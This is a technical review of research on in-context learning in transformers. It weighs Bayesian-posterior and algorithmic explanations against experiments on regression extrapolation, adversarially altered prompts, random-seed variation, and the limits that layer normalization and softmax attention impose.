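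Another of their experiments shows that the prior can predict which functions a network prefers when the context is ambiguous. They trained transformers on sums of sine and cosine waves with ten possible frequencies. When every training function could contain all ten, the networks favored no frequency on short prompts. Otherwise, they favored whichever frequencies, low or high, were more common in training. If the preference for low frequencies came from a bias toward simple functions built into the architecture, a training set biased toward high frequencies would not have reversed it.

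### Weighing predictors by fit and complexity

A wider prior describes what a network learned, but not why it learned this instead of the posterior with the lower training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers a quantitative answer that uses no information about the network's weights. It compares two predictors: M, the finite-task posterior, and G, the posterior under the distribution that generated the tasks. For regression, G is ridge regression. The network's output is modeled as

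p × M(context) + (1 − p) × G(context),

where the log odds of M against G, log(p/(1 − p)), are

γN^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and L is each predictor's average loss on the training tasks. K is the predictor's complexity, measured as the compressed size of its code and stored data. Longer training gives more weight to the difference in loss, as in the trade-off Carroll and colleagues proposed. For instance, if α is 0.5, quadrupling the training steps doubles the first term.

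The researchers tested the formula on regression, classification and predicting balls drawn from an urn. They varied the context length, dimension and network width to get 72 conditions, each with 11 training runs on lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. For each condition, they fitted only α, β and γ on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and kept the rest for testing. The formula closely matched the networks' outputs on both the fitted and the held-out combinations. In regression, the average R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

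It also predicted that the time at which a network switches from G to M grows faster than the number of tasks. Experiments with urns broadly confirmed this, although the networks with the most tasks moved toward M more slowly than predicted. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway. In regression, lowering the rate during training removed this plateau when the warm-up lasted 500 steps, but not when it lasted 5,000. In three of the classification conditions, a good fit also required multiplying the code size of G by five.

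The formula predicts outputs from loss and complexity alone, which challenges the claim that we need to know the mechanism. But the evaluation covered only sequences from training tasks, where many implementations of ridge regression give the same answers. We cannot tell from the formula whether a network that matches G on ordinary inputs will still match it when the inputs are tripled.

The formula is also not a posterior mean under one combined prior, because p is the same for every context. Suppose M uses the two tasks w = +1 and w = −1, G uses a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the noise variance is 1 and p is 0.5. For ten copies of (1, 3), M predicts 1.0 and G predicts 2.7, so the formula gives about 1.9. A Bayesian who put half the prior probability on the two tasks and half on the Gaussian would use the context to reweight them. These ten examples favor the Gaussian by about five million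 to one, so the posterior mean would be 2.7. In the model, the choice between predictors is therefore Bayesian during training but is not updated from the prompt.

The researchers conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This is reasonable, but the assumptions have to be chosen before the result is known. Their formula meets this standard for the held-out combinations of training time and task diversity, because they had already fixed both predictors and all three parameters.

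### Gradient descent as limited Bayesian inference

To reconcile the two theories, Panwar and colleagues suggest instead that transformers may resemble gradient descent because it is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that their limited capacity allows. They did not run an experiment to test this hypothesis. They support it mainly with earlier findings that shallow transformers match gradient descent on linear regression and that deeper ones come closer to the Bayes prediction.

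For a single linear attention layer, the hypothesis follows from the algebra of squared error. Of the functions the layer can compute, the one with the lowest loss is also the closest to the posterior mean on the training distribution. On symmetric, noiseless tasks, that function is the preconditioned gradient step.

Results from deeper networks do not support the claim about gradient descent in particular. Linear attention models with several layers beat the same number of plain gradient steps, so plain gradient descent was not the best approximation available to them. The network that Carroll and colleagues trained on 128 tasks first matched ridge regression and later the finite-task posterior. Limited capacity cannot explain this change either, because the network's capacity was the same throughout.

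Even where the hypothesis holds, it does not predict extrapolation, because "best" refers to an average over training prompts. In the table above, the linear attention layer and ridge regression are equally good approximations on the training contexts, and both are exact there for a Gaussian prior. But when the context contains (2, 6) twice, the linear attention layer gives 8.0 and ridge regression gives 2.7. To predict which answer the network will give, we need to know what it can compute, which depends on its architecture rather than the prior.

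### A tempered posterior on longer inputs

One recent Bayesian account, *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026), includes the architecture. It studies a problem in which each observation Xᵢ is a random count with its own hidden mean θᵢ. All the means in a sequence come from one unknown distribution G, and the network has to estimate every θᵢ from the counts. G is the task, and each training sequence uses a new G.

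Their main theorem shows that the posterior itself can generalize to tasks absent from training. In their training prior, every distribution G consists of a small number of possible means with random positions and weights. Under this prior, the posterior mean's extra error relative to someone who knows the true G shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of counts. This holds for every G on a bounded range, including continuous distributions that never occur in training. The posterior generalizes to a new distribution because some training distributions produce almost the same counts.

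Tests of a transformer trained in this way on sequences of 512 counts, with ten possible means per sequence, supported the theorem. On two families of test distributions constructed differently from the training ones, the transformer had lower error than a classical method that estimates G by maximum likelihood. Bayesian predictions can therefore be accurate even for a task with zero prior probability. The posterior fails when no training task is similar enough to the new one, as with w = 3 and the two-task prior.

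On sequences longer than those in training, the architecture becomes important. The transformer had no information about position and let every token attend to all the others. Its output for a given count therefore depends only on that count and on the proportions of the different counts in the sequence. Repeating the whole sequence leaves the proportions, and so the outputs, unchanged. If the network computes the posterior mean at length n, it must treat a sequence of length n_test as if it contained only n observations with the same proportions. It then uses the weights

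prior(G) × (likelihood of the sequence under G)^(n/n_test).

Statisticians call this a tempered or fractional posterior. The exact posterior would use an exponent of 1.

Cannella and colleagues tested this prediction on transformers trained on only 2, 5 or 10 distributions, so that they could calculate the posterior exactly. They sampled 2,000 sets of each size and selected ones where the posterior mean made large errors, which made it easier to judge differences between predictors. After 200,000 training steps, they gave the networks longer sequences and compared the outputs with tempered posteriors for a range of exponents. The outputs matched most closely at an exponent of about n/n_test. This held for all three numbers of distributions, though results varied more between runs for 5 and 10.

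This prediction of behavior outside the training range was correct, and it used both theories. It took the distributions to be weighed from the prior and the exponent from the architecture. The training prior alone would have given an exponent of 1.

The linear attention layer in the table behaves the same way on longer contexts. It was trained on two examples, so the exponent for ten copies of (1, 3) is 2/10. This reduces Σxy from 30 to 6 and Σx² from 10 to 2, and ridge regression with penalty 1 then gives 6/3 = 2.0, which matches the layer's output. But tempering cannot explain the output of 8.0 for two copies of (2, 6), because that context is the same length as those in training.

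### Functions outside the training class

A prior can be wider than the list of training tasks and still exclude most functions. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers with 20-dimensional inputs, each on one of three function classes: linear functions, weighted sums of the squared inputs, and small neural networks. They tested each transformer on all three classes. For comparison, they fitted a model from the transformer's training class to the test context with 1,000 steps of gradient descent.

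Each transformer reached an error near zero on its own class. On the other classes, its error approached that of the comparison model as the context grew. For example, a transformer trained on linear functions treated quadratic data as a linear regression problem. Linear regression cannot fit sums of squares, because x and −x have the same label and are equally likely, so the best linear function through the origin is zero.

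Wang and colleagues increased the number of linear training vectors from 1,000 to 1,000,000, far above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, and saw no improvement on quadratic functions or neural networks. They argue that the earlier result involved only a mild distribution shift. Their own result limits how wide the implied prior can be. The prior may include all linear functions, but it gives no useful weight to quadratic ones.

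On function classes they weren't trained on, the transformers trained on linear or quadratic functions had a sharp peak in error at 20 examples. Least squares has the same peak because 20 weights can fit 20 labels exactly, but often only with very large values. A posterior that treated the misfit as noise would shrink the weights and avoid most of the peak. So these transformers behaved as if the labels followed their training class without noise, even when the context contradicted this.

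Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three classes together and tested it on four others, including cubic functions and a different type of neural network. Its error was close to that of whichever single-class transformer did best on the new functions. They explain this result with a formula for the posterior under a mixture of linear tasks. Under mild conditions, the formula gives more weight to the component that fits the context better. It also favors components whose training inputs resemble the test inputs, because in this mixture the inputs carry information about the task. They checked this numerically using the formula, not a trained transformer.

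Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in the language model Llama-3-8B. When it had to learn a random rule that assigned word vectors to ten classes, its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of examples. It did much better when it only had to retrieve a label it had already seen for the same vector. A small transformer did well on a similar task when it had encountered the rules in training. They therefore attribute the language model's failure to the unfamiliar rule, not to the difficulty of the task. However, nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text, so this result is weaker evidence about its prior.

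Both theories can account for the experiments with a single training class. A network that runs a linear regression algorithm will fit a linear function to any labels, and a posterior confined to linear functions will do much the same. The difficulty for the Bayesian account is saying in advance how far the prior extends. In other experiments, transformers trained on two subspaces could handle the directions between them, and transformers trained on three cosine waves could predict unseen blends of those waves, although these test functions also had zero or negligible probability in training. The claim that networks select from the range seen in training makes a prediction only if we specify whether that range is the list of tasks, their span or the whole function class.

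## Where standard transformers depart from textbook regression algorithms

A named algorithm is easier to refute than a prior of unspecified width, because it gives a definite output for every context. If a standard transformer runs least squares, or enough gradient or Newton steps to reach the same answer, it should solve noiseless linear problems of any size and in any direction once the context has enough examples. Three groups of researchers tested this and found that their networks often failed to do so. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of language models applied to structured data, warns more generally that a model can match another system's outputs and accuracy without sharing its computation or robustness.

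### Precision and the length of w

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained transformers on noiseless regression with 20 examples in five dimensions and had them output the weight vector w itself. With this much noiseless data, the posterior mean and the least-squares solution both equal w exactly. Gradient descent, if run for long enough, reaches the limit of the 32-bit arithmetic used here, a squared error of around 10⁻¹⁴. If each layer carried out one or more steps of gradient descent, deeper networks should approach this limit.

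At first, the error fell faster with depth than gradient descent's error falls with each step, consistent with what Fu and colleagues found. But the gains soon shrank, with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The best squared error was about 10⁻⁸, roughly a million times the limit.

With an error this small, the entries of w are still right to about four decimal places, so least squares still predicts the network's outputs very well on ordinary contexts. The stall shows only that the network does not carry out the algorithm exactly. Least squares will also predict how the network extrapolates if the discrepancy stays small on other contexts.

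Liu and colleagues tested a 12-layer transformer on vectors w about ten times as long as those in training, keeping the input distribution the same. Such a w is extremely improbable under the Gaussian training prior, but the noiseless labels still determine it, so the posterior mean is again exact. Gradient descent's squared error should grow by a factor of only 100, because the fraction of the error that each step removes depends only on the inputs, and the remaining error therefore scales with the length of w. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about 10⁸.

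No choice of penalty, learning rate or preconditioner can explain this result. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent, GD++ and the Newton iteration are all linear in the labels, so they imply a factor of at most 100. Garg and colleagues found a milder departure of the same kind. Tripling w raised their network's error by a factor of about 47 instead of 9. Shrinking w to a third doubled the error, whereas a procedure linear in the labels would have cut it to a ninth.

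Transformers did better on shorter task vectors in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, where every training vector w had length 1. The posterior therefore gives probability only to vectors of length 1. With a little assumed noise and a long context, its squared error on a w of length 0.5 would be about 0.25, no better than always predicting zero, while least squares would be exact. Transformers trained on caps wider than about 45 degrees solved these shorter tasks almost perfectly, which matches least squares rather than the posterior.

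These experiments also differ in their standard of success. In the experiments that trained networks on caps, an error below 0.01 counted as good generalization when networks were compared. That threshold is a million times the best error in the precision experiments, so a network can follow least squares closely enough to meet it and still be far less accurate than the best network in those experiments.

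### Networks trained on exact gradients

Liu and colleagues also tried to teach networks the algorithm directly. They gave each network a context and a trial value of w, and trained it to output the gradient of the squared error. They could then run ordinary gradient descent with the network's output in place of the true gradient.

Two three-layer networks without softmax learned this task with a squared error of about 10⁻¹³. One used linear attention, and the other used BaseConv, which combines weighted sums along the sequence with multiplication of pairs of numbers. Inside the loop, both solved problems like those in training with a squared error of about 10⁻¹².

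On longer vectors w, BaseConv's error grew about 10,000 times less than the standard transformer's. Linear attention did about as badly as the transformer, and its repeated steps diverged once the scale passed 4. Each network had matched the true gradient to about six decimal places in training, so even very close agreement with a known algorithm did not guarantee that a network would extrapolate as the algorithm does.

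Stray terms like those discussed earlier may explain the difference. Three linear attention layers can produce terms containing up to the 27th power of the data, while three BaseConv layers reach at most the 8th. Quadrupling the labels and the trial w could multiply a 27th-power term by about 10¹⁶, but an 8th-power term by only about 65,000. Liu and colleagues did not trace the divergence to particular terms, so this is a conjecture.

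They found a similar contrast on simple differential equations. Each task was an equation

u′(t) = α₁c(t) + α₂u(t) + α₃

with hidden coefficients, and the network had to infer from 25 solved examples how the solution depends on the input function c and the starting value. This problem also reduces to least squares. A 12-layer transformer had a squared error of about 10⁻⁴ on ordinary equations. The error rose to nearly 1 when the experimenters widened the range of coefficients, changed the smoothness of c or widened the range of starting values. BaseConv, again inside a loop, reached about 10⁻¹⁰ and almost exactly matched gradient descent on the unfamiliar equations as well.

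In this case, a known algorithm did predict how a network extrapolates. But the experimenters had trained BaseConv on the algorithm's individual steps and supplied the loop themselves. When they trained BaseConv only on final answers, it was no more precise than the transformers.

### Training on half of the input space

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested extrapolation to new directions instead of new sizes. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers on noiseless problems with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. In one experiment, the training inputs lay in a random ten-dimensional subspace, while w varied in all 20 dimensions. In the other, w lay in such a subspace, while the inputs varied in all 20 dimensions. In both cases, they then tested the networks on the perpendicular ten-dimensional subspace.

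The table gives the squared error that each account implies after 40 examples. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 10 in every row.

| Confined in training | Test | Posterior mean | Least squares | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Inputs in the same subspace | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Inputs | Inputs in the perpendicular subspace | 0 | 0 | High |
| Vectors w | w in the same subspace | 0 | 0 | Low |
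| Vectors w | w in the perpendicular subspace | 10 | 0 | High |

When only the inputs are confined, the training prior over w still covers all directions. The distribution of the inputs cancels out of the posterior, and 40 examples are more than enough to determine the ten components of w that affect the labels. The posterior and least squares therefore both predict success on perpendicular inputs, but the network failed on them. It also failed on inputs drawn from the full space. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

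The network could still be Bayesian if it learned a narrower prior than the one the experimenters used. When every training input lies in one subspace, the part of w perpendicular to that subspace has no effect on any label, so a prior in which w had no such part would have generated the same training sequences. But the training data do not determine which of these priors the network should have learned, so the Bayesian theory can no longer predict how it will extrapolate outside the subspace.

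This defense does not work for least squares, because its formula treats all directions alike. Least squares might still be part of the explanation if the network applied it only to the part of each input inside the training subspace. Hill and colleagues tested this idea with blended inputs, multiplying the part inside the training subspace by t and the perpendicular part by 1 − t.

Least squares on the projected inputs would treat the effect of the perpendicular part as noise. At t = 0.5, the labels have variance 5, and half of this comes from the part that the projection ignores. With 40 examples in ten dimensions, the expected squared error of projected least squares is 2.5 × (1 + 10/29), or about 3.4. Ordinary least squares would make no error. The transformer matched neither method, and its error rose gradually as the perpendicular part grew.

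These tests do not rule out an iterative algorithm that works on re-encoded inputs. A transformer first multiplies each input by learned weights, and training inputs from one subspace do little to determine the weights for perpendicular directions. If the network scaled those directions down to a tenth of their normal size, the corresponding eigenvalues would be 100 times smaller, and ten gradient steps that solve an ordinary problem might recover only about 10% of w. The rescaling would not affect exact least squares. Nobody has shown that this happened in these networks. If it did, predicting the failure would require knowing the encoding as well as the algorithm.

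Hill and colleagues also rescaled the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The posterior and least squares would make no error at any of these scales, but the error of a transformer trained at a single scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from that scale. A transformer trained on a mixture of scales 1, 2 and 3 deteriorated much less. This is further evidence that success at new scales depends on the range of scales in training, which is not part of the least squares formula.

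### Training on half of the tasks

When the experimenters instead confined w to a subspace during training, the posterior and least squares gave different predictions for tasks with w perpendicular to that subspace. With a little assumed noise, the posterior mean again approaches the projection of w onto the subspace, which is zero for these tasks. Least squares would recover any w after 20 examples. The transformer failed on the perpendicular tasks, as the posterior predicts.

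The network's behavior on training tasks also fit the posterior better than least squares. A predictor restricted to the q-dimensional subspace containing w needs only q noiseless examples to determine w. Least squares in 20 dimensions has no such restriction, so after ten examples it would still have a squared error of about 5 on a w from a ten-dimensional subspace. Hill and colleagues trained networks with q equal to 5, 10 and 15, and in each case the error leveled off after about q examples. The networks had evidently learned which subspace contained the training tasks.

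To examine the network's estimate of w more directly, they fitted a weight vector to its answers, as Akyürek and colleagues did. The fitted vector's component in the training subspace had an average length of 0.35, and its perpendicular component had an average length of 0.04. The vector's direction is consistent with a projected estimate, but the lengths are hard to interpret because a typical training vector has a length of about 3.

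The failure on perpendicular tasks is good evidence against least squares but weak evidence for the posterior, because the optimal linear attention layer makes the same projection as the posterior. Kwon and colleagues' two-subspace results also fit that layer better than the posterior.

The formula for the linear attention layer does not determine the result of the experiment with confined inputs. If all the training inputs lie in one subspace, the training loss does not constrain the preconditioner in perpendicular directions, so the layer's behavior there would depend on its initial weights and the optimizer. Neither the posterior nor least squares correctly predicts both experiments, and the preconditioned step predicts only one of them.

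A transformer trained on noisy labels and tested on noiseless ones performed about as well as ridge regression, but worse than least squares and worse than a transformer trained without noise. Both theories can explain this, because ridge regression with the penalty matched to the training noise is also the posterior mean.

### A warning sign in the network's activations

Hill and colleagues looked for signs of these failures inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the activation vectors just before the final output and calculated the directions in which these vectors varied most. On prompts from the training subspace, two directions accounted for most of the variation, and they were almost the same for every prompt. They call this stable pair a spectral signature. On prompts perpendicular to that subspace, the variation was spread over more directions, which changed from prompt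 to prompt.

They turned the signature into a test by measuring how closely each prompt's two main directions matched a reference pair. They used prompts in the training subspace to estimate a region that should contain 95% of such prompts.

| Network trained on | New prompts from the training subspace inside the region | Perpendicular prompts inside the region |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace | 94% | 19% |
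| All 20 dimensions | 91% | 93% |

The network trained on all 20 dimensions treated both kinds of prompt alike, so the difference in the other network comes from its training rather than from the subspaces themselves. A closer match with the reference directions was also correlated with lower error. But this correlation was calculated across prompts from both subspaces, so it may mainly reflect the difference between the two groups, and it is weaker evidence that the signature can predict which prompts within a group will have large errors.

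A user could use the signature to detect when a network is working outside its training distribution, but not to predict what the network will output there. Two networks could both lose the signature on the same prompt and give completely different answers.

### Altered examples as a test of the algorithm

If two predictors run the same algorithm, an altered prompt that causes an error in one should cause the same error in the other. Anwar and colleagues used this idea to compare standard transformers with gradient descent, least squares and each other. Each problem had 20 dimensions and 40 noiseless examples. They chose a wrong target output, altered a few examples until one predictor gave that output, and then tested a different predictor on the altered prompt.

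Without noise, the posterior is generally undefined on an altered context, but as the noise goes to zero, the posterior mean again approaches the least-squares solution. Both accounts therefore predict that, in this test, a prompt that steers least squares to the target should also steer the transformer there. If the transformer takes a single gradient step, prompts designed with the formula for linear attention should steer it to the target.

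The altered examples can be far from anything in training. Under least squares, changing one label by 1 typically moves the prediction by about 0.16. Moving the prediction by 10 therefore requires changing that label by about 60, while ordinary labels have a standard deviation of about 4.5. The network closely matches least squares on ordinary contexts, but this is little evidence of how it behaves when a label is that extreme.

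Prompts designed against a single gradient step did not steer standard transformers to the chosen targets at any depth tested, although the prompts did move the outputs far from the right answer.

The comparison with least squares gave more mixed results. On prompts designed against least squares, the 16-layer transformer's outputs were never close to those of least squares, and the 12-layer and 2-layer transformers' outputs were only sometimes close. The other transformers' outputs stayed close. The disagreement grew as the target moved further from the right answer.

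The match was worse in the other direction. When the experimenters altered three inputs to mislead a transformer, its output differed much more from that of least squares on the same prompt. Anwar and colleagues suggest that transformers have weaknesses that least squares lacks. This would make sense if a transformer computes something close to least squares plus some errors, because a search for misleading inputs would find ones that trigger those errors. When the experimenters altered labels instead of inputs, the asymmetry appeared only in the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers.

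Different training can move a transformer even further from least squares. When Anwar and colleagues included altered examples in the training prompts, the networks became much more robust to such examples. Training on prompts with three altered examples also helped when the test prompts had seven. Briefly retraining an ordinary network on altered examples worked about as well as including them from the start. These networks cannot be running least squares on such prompts, because least squares does not discount outliers. The Bayes predictor under the new training distribution would, so the Bayesian theory better explains the direction of the change.

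### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The experiments with altered examples also revealed a problem with predicting from any single algorithm. Anwar and colleagues trained several transformers with the same architecture, training distribution and procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training. The networks performed similarly on ordinary tasks. The posterior is the same for all of them, and so is the output of any algorithm inferred from their behavior on those tasks.

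Among networks with three or six layers, prompts designed to mislead one network usually misled the others in the same way. This happened less as the networks got deeper. Prompts designed against large networks also transferred poorly to networks of other depths. Larger networks behaved less alike on these prompts, even though they come closer to least squares on ordinary tasks.

If two networks output 2 and 10 on the same prompt, any single prediction for both must be wrong by at least 4 for one of them. Better knowledge of the prior, the loss or the architecture cannot remove this error, because the networks share all three. Reverse-engineering one network would not be enough to predict the other unless a researcher also checked that both use the same mechanism with the same constants.

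Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is about the networks' behavior, not their mechanisms. They therefore cannot tell whether the networks run different algorithms, run the same algorithm with different parameters, or differ for some other reason.

Two networks that both run gradient descent could extrapolate very differently because of their parameters alone. Suppose each takes ten gradient steps in one dimension, one with learning rate 0.8 and the other with 0.7. If the average squared input is 1, the remaining errors are 0.2¹⁰ and 0.3¹⁰ of w, both below 0.001%, so the networks' predictions are nearly identical. If altered inputs raise the average to 5, each step multiplies the error by −3 in the first network and −2.5 in the second, and after ten steps the errors are about 59,000 and 9,500 times w. A prompt designed to make one network output a particular number would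 then fail badly on the other.

Training may also find different solvers. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives explicit weights that make a small linear attention model output the least squares solution of a simple regression problem. A trained model seemed to use an additional mechanism to fit the solution better, and the researchers conclude that the same small architecture may allow several types of solver. They did not test these solvers on queries outside the training distribution, where a difference between them would matter most.

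Another reason for caution is that the experimenters chose the altered prompts by searching for those that most easily misled one particular network, not by sampling off-prior inputs at random. The search therefore favors whatever is peculiar to that network, and networks could disagree on these prompts but agree on most others. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports consistent results across repeated training runs of ten-layer transformers with different initial weights and different training tasks, including on tasks outside the training cap.

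Random seeds can also matter on test inputs that nobody designed to mislead a network. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports that some networks trained to add shorter numbers reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums, but accuracy varied widely among ten runs that differed only in their seeds. The paper also compares 15 networks, trained by combining three sets of initial weights with five orderings of the training data, and concludes that both choices probably contributed to the variation.

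## How normalization and softmax attention limit extrapolation

Some limits on extrapolation are the same for every random seed because they come from operations built into the architecture, such as normalization, which rescales a token's internal vector to a standard size, and the softmax in attention layers. We can work out what these operations do to unusual contexts even when no textbook algorithm fits the network.

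### Polynomials with larger coefficients

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2026) distinguishes two standards for learning from context. In-distribution learning requires accurate predictions when the function, the examples and the query all come from the training distribution. Distribution-independent learning requires accurate predictions for every function in the class, every query and every set of examples that determines the function. Least squares meets the second standard for linear functions.

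For each degree from one to six, they trained a 12-layer GPT-style transformer on noiseless polynomials of one variable, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They then widened the range of the coefficients and kept the range of the inputs the same. The table gives the squared errors for degree one, where every function is a line a + bx. Nadaraya–Watson regression averages the context labels, giving more weight to inputs near the query. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on features defined by a similarity function, the kernel. The last two rows are calculations.

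| Range of test coefficients | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±7 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 27.1 |
| Nadaraya–Watson | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Kernel ridge, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.23 |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial kernel | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Posterior mean, long context | 0 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 32.4 |
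| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 21.8 | 44.4 |

Least squares makes no error at any scale. The three kernel methods are linear in the labels, so making the coefficients ten times as large should multiply their squared errors by 100, and it roughly did. The transformer's error grew by a factor of three million. The other five degrees gave very similar curves.

Naim and colleagues attribute this collapse to the architecture, but the posterior row suggests that the training prior may also explain it. The prior gives zero probability to coefficients outside ±1. If the posterior assumes a little noise and the context is long, its mean therefore replaces each such coefficient with the nearest allowed value. When the test coefficients range up to ±s, the error is 4(s − 1)³/(9s). The transformer's error was somewhat lower than this at every larger scale, but it rose in much the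 same way. The test rules out least squares and the three kernel methods, but it is much weaker evidence against the Bayesian theory.

Naim and colleagues got a clearer result by changing the inputs. They trained a network on lines with inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The network's error rose sharply, although the test inputs were no larger in magnitude than those in training. The posterior and least squares would both still be exact on these inputs.

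Training on a wider range helped with large coefficients but made the network less accurate on small ones. A network trained on inputs and coefficients up to ±10 had an error of only 0.49 on the largest test coefficients, but its error on coefficients within ±1 was 0.13 instead of 0.000009. With a training range of ±100, the errors exceeded 2,000 even on functions well inside that range.

### Why final normalization bounds the output

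Many transformers normalize the query token's vector one last time before the readout turns it into a prediction. Layer normalization takes a vector z with d entries, subtracts their mean from each entry, and divides the result by √(v + ε), where v is the variance of the entries and ε is a small positive constant. It then multiplies the i-th entry by a learned scale γᵢ and adds a learned shift βᵢ.

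After the subtraction, the squared length of the vector is dv. The division reduces this to dv/(v + ε), which is always less than d. Including the scales and shifts, the length of the final vector is at most

max|γᵢ| × √d + ‖β‖,

however large z was. A continuous readout has a largest and a smallest value on this bounded set. There is therefore a number B such that the prediction stays between −B and B for every possible prompt.

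For a linear readout without a constant term, B is at most the length of the readout vector times the expression above. With 256 entries, scales of 1, no shifts and a readout vector of length 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 16 = 8. Such a network could not output 20, 24 or 30, which are the predictions of ridge regression, one gradient step and least squares, respectively, for two copies of (1, 30). Every non-constant polynomial exceeds B in absolute value somewhere, so no training can make the network match one everywhere. An attacker who alters one example also cannot push the network's output beyond B, but could make a linear attention layer output any number.

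Normalization earlier in the network does not guarantee this. In the usual design, each attention or feed-forward layer reads a normalized vector but adds its output to an unnormalized running total, which can carry large numbers to the readout.

This seems to conflict with *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), which proves that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network bounds its average output after training. But that guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights, since other weights with the same minimal training loss can produce arbitrarily large outputs. The bound from final normalization holds for any weights. Ziomek and colleagues value bounded outputs for safety, for example in a robot controller that receives unusually bright camera images. A bounded output can still be wrong,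 and it must be wrong wherever the target is a polynomial that exceeds the bound.

The theorem bounds the output but does not determine its value. As the query grew in magnitude, the polynomial networks' predictions leveled off at one value for large positive queries and another for large negative ones. These values hardly depended on the context. For one network trained on straight lines, they were −0.39 and 0.15.

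### Removing the bound

If final normalization only clipped a correct answer, removing it should restore that answer. When Naim and colleagues removed it from a trained network, the error on ordinary lines rose from 0.000009 to 434. This is weak evidence against clipping, because the readout was trained on normalized vectors. They therefore trained a new network without final normalization. It was just as accurate on ordinary lines, but its error on coefficients up to ±10 was 36, compared with 27 for the original.

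They also multiplied all the labels in a prompt by the same factor. Least squares would multiply its prediction by that factor too, but the new network's outputs grew much less. Training with a final normalization scale fixed at 2 did not help either. The bound exists, but it does not explain the errors at these scales.

Least squares needs a division, which linear attention cannot perform. Layer normalization can supply this division because it divides by a number that depends on the data. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* reports trained models that used layer normalization for most of the division, although at least one training run may have found another method.

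### Attention that concentrates on a few examples

The second limit comes from attention. The softmax gives each token a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. If the highest of n scores exceeds all the others by at least Δ, its token receives a weight of at least

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)).

A prompt with 40 examples and a query has 81 tokens. If the highest attention score exceeds every other score by 4, its token gets at least 41% of the weight, and a gap of 8 gives it at least 97%. Scores are dot products of query and key vectors, so unusually large inputs can widen the gap until most of the examples get almost no weight.

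Naim and colleagues measured this with the effective context size, 1/Σaᵢ², where the aᵢ are the attention weights. It equals n if all n weights are equal and 1 if a single token receives all the weight. They kept the context examples in the training range and drew queries from a wider one. In the first layer of the network trained on lines, the average effective size fell to about 1.8 for queries between −9 and 9. The whole network may still have used more than two tokens, because different attention heads can focus on different tokens and later layers can recover information.

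They also proved that, for a very large query x, one softmax layer without normalization or positional information outputs approximately xa + b. Here a depends on the weights and the number of context tokens, while the tokens' values affect only b. In regression, the context should determine the coefficient of x, so this layer cannot follow new linear functions at large x.

A single large number in the context can cause a similar failure. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. When a sequence contained the number 70, nearly all the attention went to it, and the network answered yes even if other numbers were negative. The network could still classify the numbers correctly one at a time. In this case, one can predict the error from the attention weights, because the answer follows the sign of the largest number.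 But a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model handled large numbers in this task, so softmax attention does not make the error inevitable.

They replaced the exponential with the function (1 + b|z|)ⁿ for positive scores z and its reciprocal for negative ones, where b and n are learned. If b = 1 and n = 2, a score of 10 receives 121 times the weight of a score of 0, compared with about 22,000 times under the softmax. The replacement improved extrapolation on both the positive-number task and linear functions.

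In one simple model, the error on unfamiliar inputs can be calculated exactly from the attention weights. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which every input is one of K perpendicular unit vectors and the context contains all of them with their labels. A softmax layer only has to copy the label of the vector that matches the query. If the test vectors are perpendicular to all the training vectors, every attention score is zero and the layer outputs the average label. Its error is 1 − 1/K of the label variance, or 90% for ten vectors, whereas least squares and the posterior mean would make no error.

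The same thing can happen even when the test vectors lie in the span of the training vectors. Suppose the training vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising both scores equally does not change the softmax weights, so the layer learns only about the difference between the two directions. If the test vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 and the query is the first, both scores are zero. The layer then averages the two labels instead of copying the correct one.

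### Interventions on attention

Concentrated attention is a plausible cause of failures on large inputs, but it does not explain failures on larger coefficients. Naim and colleagues flattened the attention weights by dividing the scores by a temperature. On coefficients up to ±10, a temperature of 2 raised the error from 27 to 30, and almost uniform attention raised it to 41. Training with a temperature from the start gave an error of 30. Linear attention and three other replacements for the softmax gave errors between 28 and 38.

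They also trained a network with neither attention nor normalization. It encoded each example separately, averaged the results, and passed the average and the query through a feed-forward network. Its error was 42. Since such different architectures failed to a similar degree, their shared training distribution seems a more likely cause than any one component.

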